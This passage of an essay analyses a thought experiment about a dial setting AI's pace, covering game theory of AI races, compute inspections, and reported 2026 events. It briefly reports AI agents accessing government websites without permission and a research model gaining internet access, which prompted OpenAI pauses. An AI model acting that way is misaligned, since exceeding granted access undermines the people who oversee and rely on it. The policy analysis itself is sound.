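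Someone who still can't choose a direction can most usefully say what evidence would help them decide. Cotra asked Narayanan whether there was some level of capability that humanity shouldn't develop without years of preparation. He said it depended on information that people didn't have yet, such as whether attackers in cybersecurity were gaining on defenders as AI improved. If they were, it might be time to consider where to slow down. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders to measure this. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had run one in which the defending systems had to respond within seconds. It ended in 2016, and as far as he knew in 2025, nobody had repeated it.

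## The objection that no such dial exists

Some people would refuse to choose a setting, even if they could predict exactly what each one would bring, because no such dial will ever exist. This objection is weak, since people learn a great deal from impossible examples. A stronger objection is that the dial leaves out whatever makes the pace of AI hard to change, so people who get used to thinking about it will make worse decisions about real laws and treaties.

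### Learning from impossible examples

Philosophers have used impossible examples since Plato, who discussed justice by imagining a ring that made its wearer invisible. McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, explains that such examples can isolate a single factor. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a person's intentions can make an act wrong. Real cases differ in too many ways to settle this, but a philosopher can invent two people who make the same movements with the same results, except that one intends the harm and the other only foresees it. If most people judge the two acts differently, that is some evidence that intentions matter.

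The dial isolates speed in the same way, so people can judge a slower pace separately from the treaty, recession or war that might cause it.

Saying that the dial doesn't exist doesn't answer the thought experiment. *Academic Philosophy*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, gives the example of a philosopher who asks what people could know if they were brains in vats. Replying that nobody can build such a vat misses the question, because arguing that a premise is false is irrelevant to what would follow if it were true.

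An impossible example can still mislead people. McMahan defends the use of the "ticking bomb" case, in which torturing a captured terrorist is the only way to find a bomb before it explodes. But he thinks it often gives people the wrong idea of why the torture would be permissible. Because the bomb would kill thousands, they assume that the number of lives saved justifies the torture. He changes the example so that the terrorist has ordered his followers to torture one innocent person in a secret location. McMahan thinks it could still be permissible to torture the terrorist to find out where, even if he suffered more than the victim would. This suggests that the terrorist's responsibility for the situation matters more than the number of people saved.

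People can test their reasons for a dial setting in a similar way. Someone who would turn the dial down because AI might kill everyone can imagine that scientists have proved it won't. If they would still turn it down, they must have another reason, perhaps about jobs or the power of a few companies, and evidence about extinction may not change their answer.

### What the dial leaves out

A real slowdown needs somebody to enforce it. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ball said that preventing rogue AI might require governments to monitor all the world's computing power and license large purchases of it, as if it were uranium. He thought this would mean global governance and far more surveillance than people are used to. Wiblin, the interviewer, added that it would concentrate power. Ball also expected other groups to try to take over any agency that governments created to supervise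 leading AI companies. Teachers' unions and therapists, for example, might use it to protect jobs in their professions rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

A real slowdown would also be uneven. It would restrain the companies and countries that obeyed it, which might be the most careful ones.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction and idealisation, in *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), helps to show when such omissions matter. As Favara explains in *Abstraction and Idealization*, abstraction means leaving out some of what is true about a subject, while idealisation means adding something false. Describing people as having a limited ability to reason is an abstraction, because it omits a lot but is true. Describing them as perfectly rational is an idealisation. O'Neill considers abstraction harmless and unavoidable, since no description includes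 everything. She accepts idealisation in science, where physicists may assume that there is no friction, but not in reasoning about how people should act, because rules for perfectly rational people may be useless or dangerous for everyone else.

Hope (2016) says in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason* that philosophers often misunderstand O'Neill's distinction between idealisation and abstraction. He thinks the confusion comes from *Torture in Dreamland* (Shue, 2006), which criticises the ticking bomb case. Shue treats idealisation as adding something good to an example, and abstraction as removing something bad. Hope replies that someone who imagines a world without slavery could describe it as adding freedom or as removing domination. O'Neill's own test is whether the description is still true.

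By O'Neill's test, the dial involves both abstraction and idealisation. The question leaves out who will run the leading AI companies in 2030, which is an abstraction. Under its terms, nobody can evade the dial and using it costs nothing. Neither is true of any real slowdown, so these are idealisations. On O'Neill's view, nobody should treat a dial setting as advice about what to do.

Favara thinks O'Neill's rule isn't enough, because people also have to consider what a description is for. The average height of adults is a fact, but it is irrelevant to most questions about justice. A false assumption can still be useful, for example to show how much a real constraint affects people's conclusions, a use Favara mentions from the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska. The dial can be used this way. If someone would turn down a dial that nobody can evade but opposes every real slowdown, their opposition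 probably depends on cheating or some other practical problem.

Comparing a person's answer about the dial with their opinion of a proposed treaty helps to locate a disagreement.

| Would they turn the dial down? | Do they support the treaty? | What their opinion probably depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They think slower is better and the treaty would work well enough |
| Yes | No | They doubt that the treaty would work, or think it would cost too much |
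| No | No | They don't think slower is better, so a better treaty may not persuade them |
| No | Yes | They want the treaty for another reason, such as its inspections |

Ball's interview shows why it is useful to separate whether a pause is desirable from whether it is possible. He discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. By Ball's account, Yudkowsky thinks that learning to control it could take a century. Ball said that a global pause "follows naturally from those assumptions", but he rejected the assumptions and also thought a pause was effectively impossible. He would not have supported one even with proof that every country would cooperate. He said this before he signed the 2026 letter on pacing, which asked for something much milder than a global pause.

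Wiblin wanted more conversations of this kind. He asked Ball to suppose that a particular danger was real, and then to name a policy that would help without having downsides that people who doubted the danger would find too great. For a 10% risk of AI escaping human control, Wiblin suggested research into how models work internally, more openness from companies, and AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Ball agreed that these would all be useful in many situations. They could both support these measures without agreeing on how likely the danger was.

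A more realistic dial can also add back, one at a time, the drawbacks that the magic dial leaves out. Suppose two people think that half speed would make the future 5 points better. They then learn that an international agency would have to enforce it, and that someone might use the agency to seize power, which would make the future 50 points worse. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the chance of this is below 5/50, or 10%. If one person puts the chance at 2% and the other at 20%, they would choose the same setting on the magic dial, but only the first would support the agency, and they would know that they disagree about the chance of a power seizure.

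### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Even if the best dial setting were half speed everywhere, a law that slows only some AI companies might not be an improvement. The theory of the second best, published by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster in 1956, explains why. An economy must meet certain conditions to be fully efficient, so that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of these conditions, it is generally no longer best to meet the others.

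For example, suppose a factory has no competitors and pollutes a river. The lack of competition encourages it to produce too little, which keeps prices high, but not having to pay for the pollution encourages it to produce too much. Suppose competition would lead to extra goods worth $2 million more to customers than they cost to make, but making them would do $3 million of damage to the river. An ideal economy would have both competition and pollution controls. But if the government can't control the pollution, introducing competition leaves people $1 million worse off.

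A partial slowdown of AI can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a careful company will build a dangerous system in four years and a careless one will build one in five. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if the careless company gets there first. If the careful company gets there first, the chance is 10%, minus one percentage point for each extra year it takes.

| Slowdown | Who gets there first | Chance of catastrophe |
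|---|---|---|
| None | Careful company, after 4 years | 10% |
| Both companies at half speed | Careful company, after 8 years | 6% |
| Only the careful company at half speed | Careless company, after 5 years | 30% |
| Only the careful company, slowed by a tenth | Careful company, after about 4 years and 5 months | 9.6% |

With the magic dial, half speed is much better than the baseline. But a government that can restrain only the careful company would triple the danger if it slowed that company to half speed. It can still reduce the danger slightly by slowing the company by less than a fifth. At 80% of its normal speed, the careful company would take five years and lose its lead.

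Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, emphasises that the effect of any policy change depends on its context. If the careless company were nine years away instead of five, slowing only the careful one to half speed would be as good as slowing both. The same law could therefore succeed in one situation and be disastrous in another.

Lipsey was criticising a simpler rule from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who argued that when neither the best nor the second-best outcome is achievable, governments should often meet whichever ideal conditions they can. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would slow the companies it can reach if it had no idea how far behind the others were. But if the careless company is only a year behind, the law is just as risky whether or not the government knows that.

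*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, published in the Cato Journal, dismisses the theory as a blackboard model that can't help with public issues. This is too harsh, but the theory is easy to misuse. It implies that a step towards the ideal may do harm, but not which steps will. Almost any policy has some imperfection, so an opponent of a treaty needs to say which missing condition would make it harmful. In the example, the missing condition is control over the careless company.

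*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues, against a common view, that the theory affects the principles behind policies as well as the policies themselves. One example is the principle that no company should improve its AI faster than safety research can keep up. This is sensible if every company follows it, but if only careful companies do, it may put a careless one in the lead. Even someone who would use this principle to set the dial might therefore have to revise it before advising a real company.

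One way to avoid this problem is to specify a dial that affects only the companies a government can control. A person setting it would then have to consider what everyone else would do. Their answer would be more useful for policy, but it would no longer show how fast they want AI as a whole to progress.

### Is the order of technologies more important?

Another objection is that speed is the wrong thing to control, because what matters is which technologies arrive first. Bostrom called this idea "differential technological development" in 2002. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies.

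The order in which dangerous technologies arrive can change the total danger. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered viruses have a 10% chance, but AI that turned out well would end the danger from viruses. If AI comes first, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes is 80%. If the viruses come first, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Having the viruses come first is better only if people use the extra time to reduce AI's risk to below about 11%.

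In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters that remove viruses and software with fewer security flaws. Ball described some defences of this kind to 80,000 Hours. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers and the sequences they ask for, public health agencies could constantly look for new pathogens, and manufacturers could prepare to make vaccines quickly.

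Speeding up a defence can work as well as slowing AI. Suppose AI will be able to design a terrible virus in four years. The defence requires a model that will exist in three years, and then factories that take 18 months to build, so it will be six months late. If AI progress ran at half speed, the model would arrive after six years and the factories would be ready after seven and a half, six months before AI could design the virus. But if AI progress continues at its current speed and governments build the factories in nine months, the defence will also be ready in time, by three months.

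People who prefer faster factories can still answer the dial question by saying how fast AI should progress given the defences that governments are likely to build. In January 2025, Buterin himself discussed slowing AI in an emergency by cutting the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

A dial with separate controls for dangerous and defensive AI would avoid most of this objection. But it would be harder to imagine, because one model may be able to design both vaccines and viruses. Supporters of defensive acceleration face the same difficulty, since they have to find technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

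Some critics object to the kind of AI companies are building. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers concentrate on autonomous systems that outperform people, when they should be building tools that help people create and cooperate. The paper describes the present approach as unproductive and dangerous, and says it tends to give power to an engineering elite. At half speed, companies would build the same systems, but later. Someone who agrees might still turn the dial down to give the alternatives time to develop, but a control that changed the direction of research would help them more.

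### Are institutions the real problem?

Kapoor and colleagues think that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* sorts views by whether people take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles between new capabilities and their effects. Many AI chief executives seem to take only the potential seriously. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower progress in capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. Other people concentrate on the obstacles and want to fit AI into existing professions and rules. The missing quadrant is for people who take both seriously, and Kapoor and colleagues think there are too few of them.

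The main example is medicine. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the next question should be how to speed up the trials, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

Suppose it takes two years to design a drug and eight to test it. If doubling the speed of AI progress halved the design time, patients would get the drug after nine years instead of ten. If regulators found a safe way to halve the testing time, patients would get it after six. Someone who would turn the dial up mainly to get new medicines should probably care more about reforming trials.

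Kapoor and colleagues still accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time" to shape a technology's effects. But they object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. On this view, a slowdown would help a country that used the time to reform its institutions more than one that used it to protect them from change.

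Institutions would also limit AI's effects less if AI could improve itself quickly and do more of the work people do now. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan to test for it regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If later agents start to pass review, AI may be able to outpace institutions by more than Kapoor and colleagues now expect, and the dial's setting will matter more.

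A dial for AI progress can't completely avoid this objection, because it can't reform a hospital or a court. We could test how much this matters to a person's answer by imagining a second dial that controls the speed of institutional reform. A person who would leave AI alone as long as they could speed up reform is worried about how well society is prepared, but if they would still slow AI, they have another concern as well.

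### When an answer sounds like a declaration of loyalty

People may also avoid the question because of how others will interpret their answer. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz described a different dial, the Dial of Progress, to explain why Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom he considered highly intelligent, had published such weak arguments about the dangers of AI. He thought they believed the public couldn't handle nuance. On this view, society has a single dial for how much it restricts what people do, in everything from housing and energy to AI. Any warning about AI leads to more restrictions everywhere, so people who want more houses and power stations should defend AI too, whether or not each argument is sound.

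Mowshowitz's example from the COVID pandemic was an exchange between Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson in March 2020. Hanson wanted to let small groups choose to catch the virus in a controlled way and then isolate. Cowen replied that only "a very blunt set of messages" could reach the public, and that permitting a careful experiment would in practice encourage people to let the virus spread freely.

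The magic dial differs from the Dial of Progress because it changes only the pace of AI and doesn't restrict anyone. The Dial of Progress also moves through many small decisions that arguments can influence, while arguing about the magic dial doesn't move it. A person can therefore turn one up and the other down without contradiction. Mowshowitz wrote that he would turn the Dial of Progress up as far as it was likely to go, although he thought there was a very real risk that AI would kill everyone. He hoped that a more prosperous society would make better decisions, including about AI. He also thought that if AI had a separate dial, progress elsewhere would make people less desperate to keep AI moving quickly.

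Mowshowitz thought his theory was incomplete, and some of his readers had doubts about it. One found the single dial useful for predicting how people argue, but not for explaining why they argue that way. Another pointed out that most people want governments to regulate superweapons and don't see this as opposing progress. That suggests the public can make exceptions for technologies it regards as weapons.

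Hanson also objected to how Mowshowitz had described his views. Hanson expected people's descendants to change a great deal, but didn't think "extinction" was the right word. He asked whether humanity's ancestors of a million years ago were extinct just because people today are so different. Mowshowitz apologised for not checking with him first and changed the wording. A short answer about the speed of AI progress is at least as easy to misrepresent.

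Even the word "dial" can cause confusion. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a LessWrong post, describes a dial that sets the level of concern about AI. Setting it too low might get people killed, and setting it too high might delay advanced AI for a long time. Somebody who wanted slower progress would therefore turn this dial up but turn the magic dial down. The words "slower" and "faster" are safer than "down" and "up".

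Ball complained to 80,000 Hours that people sort each other into those who fear AI and want to regulate it, and those who think everything will be fine. He thinks certain words encourage this. The California bill he opposed in 2024 required developers to be able to shut down their models, and many other opponents were furious because it reminded them of science fiction about rogue AI. Ball was never especially critical of that requirement, but he thought the bill's supporters could have achieved most of what they wanted without provoking that reaction.

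Someone might refuse to name a dial setting in public because doing so could cause harm. For example, a senator who said she would halve the speed of AI might find campaigners quoting her in support of a bill she considered useless. Political philosophers have a similar worry about theories of an ideal society. *A Little Reality is a Dangerous Thing* calls this the "bad effects criticism", the claim that advocating or applying ideal principles in the real world could have disastrous results.

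She could reduce this risk by saying that she would choose half speed if it applied to every country, but would vote against the bill because it applies only to companies in one state. If she expected newspapers to report only the first part, she would have a good reason to say neither. But she could still work out which setting she preferred.

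## From an answer to a decision about real AI development

Someone who would turn the dial down wants everyone to go slower. But a company, a government or a researcher can usually change only their own behaviour, and if just one of them slows down, it may do little good or even make things worse. People who would turn the dial up have a similar problem. A researcher who joins an AI company to bring cures sooner may only fill a job that somebody equally good would have taken.

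### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

Imagine two AI companies, A and B, that must each choose to go slow or fast. The table shows how many points each outcome is worth to each company, with A's points first. The points include everything the companies care about, from profits to the risk of a catastrophe.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
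| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B each get 3 points if both go slow and 1 point if both go fast. With a worldwide dial that set the same speed for both, each would choose slow. But without the dial, each company controls only its own speed. If B goes slow, A gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 1 point by going fast and 0 by going slow. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 point each.

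Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term in July 2026 to describe the position of the leading AI companies. A chief executive in this position can honestly say that AI should slow down while running the company as fast as possible. But an executive with no wish to slow down could say the same thing, since saying it doesn't commit the company to anything. The company's willingness to accept a rule that also bound its rivals would be more informative.

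The rule would need a penalty. Going fast gains a company one point whatever its rival does, so each will go slow if it expects to lose more than one point by breaking the rule. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than two points. If they catch a quarter, it must be more than four, and if they catch none, no penalty is large enough.

Companies can also punish each other, because they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they choose every month, and each goes slow until it finds out that the other has gone fast, after which it goes fast for good. A cheating company gains 1 point a month until its rival finds out and loses 2 points a month afterwards. If δ is the chance that the race continues for another month, and the rival needs k months to find out, cheating doesn't pay as long as

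δ^k > 1/3.

Companies have to discover cheating within ten months if δ is 90%, and within three if it is 70%. A race is less likely to continue when somebody is close to a decisive breakthrough, so companies need faster inspections as AI becomes more powerful. If both companies know which month will be the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating in that month, and the agreement may collapse before then.

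Larsen and Dean propose moving computing power away from capabilities research, and they explain how inspections might work. Each company would keep a log of every job on its chips, including who ran it and which data it used. It would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Larsen and Dean think a determined company could cheat this basic system by using chips elsewhere or mislabelling its research, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

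The sorting is difficult because much research makes AI both safer and more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to use their remaining computing power for safety. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than let a company disguise capabilities research as something else.

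Inspection can also reveal information that helps competitors. Anthropic said it cut evidence from METR's study of its research because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company might therefore speed up its rivals by proving to them that it is going slowly. Inspectors could reduce this risk by keeping what they see confidential. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

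### When racing doesn't pay

A prisoner's dilemma is only one possible description of the AI race. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs a player 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes all 10 of the other's units. She then replaces the weapons with AI that might destroy everything both players own.

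If the chance of destruction is 50%, each player should copy the other. When the other player doesn't build, building has an expected value of −1 and not building is worth 0. When the other player does build, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10. The same payoffs give the best choice at other levels of danger:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the other player does |
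| 45% to 90% | Do the same as the other player |
| Above 90% | Don't build, whatever the other player does |

Grace points out that she made these numbers up and that human extinction would be far worse than losing ten times the cost of the research. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a player whose rival held back should build only if the danger was below about 8%. The upper limit would stay at 90%, because a player whose rival builds is in danger anyway.

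In the middle range, a company that trusts its rival to go slow has no reason to cheat. The two companies need reassurance more than punishment, which makes an agreement much easier to keep. Geoffrey Irving, the AI safety researcher who thought it irrational to work on capabilities after the July break-in at Hugging Face, denied that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that when one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop. Irving added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Two chief executives of similar companies may therefore be in different games if one puts the danger at 2% and the other at 40%.

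Grace also tried a model in which companies divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of the benefit of one company's safety work goes to its rival. In one case, AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom if nobody makes it safe, and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. The careful company's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety and give up its 50% chance of winning, because this gets the rival halfway to full safety. Grace doesn't think the model is very good, and other plausible figures would favour racing, but the result is a reason to doubt that a careful company must stay in front.

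### How much difference one company makes

Suppose a company is responsible for 30% of progress at the frontier, and it stops. Its rivals hire some of its researchers, take over its customers and make many of the discoveries that it would have made. If they replace 70% of its work, the frontier loses only the remaining 30% of that work:

0.30 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.09, or 9%.

A year's progress would then take a little over 13 months. Even if the company stopped for five years, AI would end up only about five and a half months behind, compared with two and a half years if the whole world went at half speed.

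The replacement rate matters as much as the company's size. The frontier would slow by 30% if rivals replaced none of the work, and not at all if they replaced all of it. They might replace more than all of it if investors moved their money to a company that spent less on safety and more on capabilities. But rivals might also relax if they felt less pressure. If they did 10% less of their own work, the frontier would slow by another 7 percentage points, for a total of 16%.

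Grace thinks even a few months' delay is valuable. During a delay, safety research continues, relations between governments may improve, and the public may change its mind quickly, as it did about COVID in February 2020. A year's delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, so it can help even if people use only a tiny part of that time well. But a delay also harms some people, and a company that stops gives up its influence over what its rivals build.

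Besides stopping or carrying on, the company could promise to slow down if certain rivals do the same. It loses nothing if they refuse, and if they accept, each company gets the 3 points that it couldn't reach alone. A company that prefers joint slowing has little excuse for not making this offer, provided the law allows it and somebody can check whether the others slow down.

### Governments and people choosing jobs

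A government can slow several companies at once. Suppose a country's companies produce 80% of frontier progress, and a law makes them go at half speed. The direct effect is to cut the world's progress by 40%. If foreign companies make up a quarter of that loss, frontier progress slows by 30%. If researchers and chip orders later move abroad, and foreign companies make up three-quarters of the loss, it slows by only 10%. A government that wanted the world to go at half speed should therefore expect its own law to fall short, and by more each year unless other countries join in.

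An individual's direct effect is tiny. Suppose the company responsible for 30% of frontier progress employs 1,000 equally productive researchers, and one of them leaves. The company hires a replacement who does 90% as much, and rivals make up for 70% of the remaining loss. Frontier progress slows by 0.0009%, or just under five minutes a year. If the person who leaves instead does 1% of the company's work, and the company can replace only half of it, the delay rises to about four hours a year.

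The same arithmetic means that a typical researcher who stays does little to speed up AI, so other considerations, such as what the person would do instead, should usually decide whether to stay. If only 1,000 people worked on safety, one more would increase their number by 0.1%. That is a much larger proportional change, but there would be little gain if the job would otherwise have gone to somebody just as good.

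Another is how colleagues respond. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that warnings from former researchers, resignations and security disclosures came before OpenAI began to consider a voluntary slowdown. It's impossible to tell how much the resignations contributed, but a few people who leave publicly can evidently get attention out of proportion to their share of the research.

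People sometimes defend taking a job in capabilities research by saying that a careful person can influence what the company builds. Grace doubts this, arguing that if the danger is that advanced AI will pursue its own goals, the good intentions of whoever switches it on will hardly matter. She admits that the world is messier than her argument and that she would still very much want to be in the room. Someone may also refuse to take part in work they consider reckless, even if they would be replaced and refusing would change nothing. That is a moral reason, like the one against causing harm with the dial.

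### Comparing the levers

The table compares four ways of slowing AI. The judgements are rough, because each lever could be strict or mild.

| Lever | Main cost | How easily people can undo it | Likely effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | Lost sales, staff and influence for that company | The company can resume in a day | Small unless rivals follow |
| Limits on computing power for research | Slower research and a large inspection system | Governments can raise or repeal the limit | Large at first, then weaker as algorithms improve |
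| Taxes on computing power or AI use | Higher prices for customers and lower profits | Governments can change the rate every year | Uncertain, because rich companies may pay and carry on |
| An international treaty | Slower AI in every member country, with intrusive inspections | Slowly, and one country's exit may restart the race | The largest, if the leading countries join |

A pause by one company is the quickest option, and no parliament has to approve it. The company can end the pause whenever it likes, so a mistaken pause does little harm, but rivals have little reason to rely on it. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded three companies that each had promised to stop or delay development if its safety measures fell behind. Each company judged for itself whether its measures had fallen behind.

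The effects of a limit on computing power depend on which uses it covers. In an example from Larsen and Dean, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, while more than half goes to serving customers. The public would lose much less than under a ban on new data centres. Fist and Khan object that such a ban would slow research but also prevent new computers from helping the economy or solving other problems. However, companies that kept their chips could switch them back to research later, so a compute overhang would remain.

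A limit on the size of each training run would be easier to check, but it might miss the most important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in AI's capabilities. He reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A law that applied only above that threshold would not have covered them.

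Taxes are easier to adjust than limits, but governments can't be sure how companies will respond. Suppose a company expects to earn three dollars for each dollar it spends on computing for research. A 50% tax raises the cost to $1.50, and the company still goes ahead. A poorer rival that expected to earn $1.20 gives up. The tax would then raise money and leave the leading company with fewer rivals, without slowing it down. A tax on customers' use of AI mainly slows adoption rather than AI progress.

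Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants an industry agreement with a narrow exemption from that law, so that companies can share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays. He would deal with China later, because he thinks American companies have to solve the problem among themselves first. This order makes sense if the American companies are far ahead, but otherwise the agreement could become the partial slowdown that puts a careless company in the lead.

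Grace also lists less formal ways to slow AI, such as persuading investors, chip makers and journals to stop helping. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some researchers sent papers to journals to establish that they had made their discoveries first, but asked the journals to delay publication indefinitely. Grace also argues that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it down, because obstructing something takes less knowledge than making it work. This is plausible if slowing AI is the only aim, but regulators who don't understand AI might slow the safest companies most.

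### What happened after earlier moratoriums

The best-known research moratorium began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared the results might spread disease. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions suited to the danger, and that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the danger came to seem smaller. In 1982, American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

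The moratorium delayed some experiments for months and gave scientists time to write rules, without stopping the field. This is close to what supporters of pacing want. But the scientists had advantages that AI companies lack. They could name the experiments that worried them, most relied on public funding, and few had products to sell. AI companies have investors to satisfy, and Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI.

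In a less happy case that Grace mentions, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved. A restriction that is easy to repeal in theory can still stay in place for decades, so anyone who supports a slowdown because it is reversible should ask for an end date.

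She also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to resist a valuable technology. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, for example, even though countries never explicitly agreed to avoid it. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because a country that refuses to clone people doesn't expect its rivals to gain a decisive military advantage from cloning. But the example does show that restraint can spread without a treaty when many people find something wrong or frightening.

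### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first slowdown followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains that the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, as did many jobs involving its new model, Astra, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

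The pause slowed only part of OpenAI's work, because smaller training runs continued, and it didn't slow OpenAI's rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down. In the two-company game, this was the outcome where one company goes slow and the other goes fast. OpenAI still had a good reason to slow down, since it needed to repair its own security whatever anybody else did.

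The new monitoring may have slowed OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could therefore do about a sixth less of that work, a loss of about two months' work over a year, although it could buy more chips to compensate.

By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. According to Siddiqui, so many customers used it that the company ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. This slowed adoption for reasons unrelated to safety. Siddiqui also reports that Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though reaching agreement might be difficult.

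The second pause was broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had also disclosed cases of AI agents accessing government websites without permission. On 28 September the company delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month.

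The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI were responsible for 30% of frontier progress and rivals replaced 70% of its work, a complete stop of that length would have delayed the frontier by just over two days. Since the August pause covered only some of the company's work, the true delay was probably shorter. Nobody could detect a two-day delay in the trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured, in which time horizons double about every 110 days.

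Grace guessed in her essay that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Fist and Khan name Altman, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis among those who have since said publicly that they would support managing the pace of AI. Progress nevertheless appears to have accelerated. It may have been even faster without their concern, but so far agreement among leaders has achieved less than she hoped.

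### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI also tried to define a slowdown that several companies could join. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" on how capable their models may become. A company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

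Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A limit might require a company to stop at a perplexity of 7 until its monitoring improved.

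Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's, a small example of the cooperation that repeated play can encourage. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One difficulty is that loss, by definition, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep its loss above the agreed limit while making its models more capable. OpenAI's proposal accounts for this by also using other tests.

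Neither text committed a company to slow down by any particular amount. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks the first check should be about monitoring, but it hasn't settled the exact threshold or what a company would have to do to pass. A threshold that companies have almost reached could stop them within weeks, but one that is several years away would change nothing until they reached it.

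### Talks with China and a lawsuit

The United States and China have begun to discuss the danger but have not agreed on how fast AI should develop. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control".

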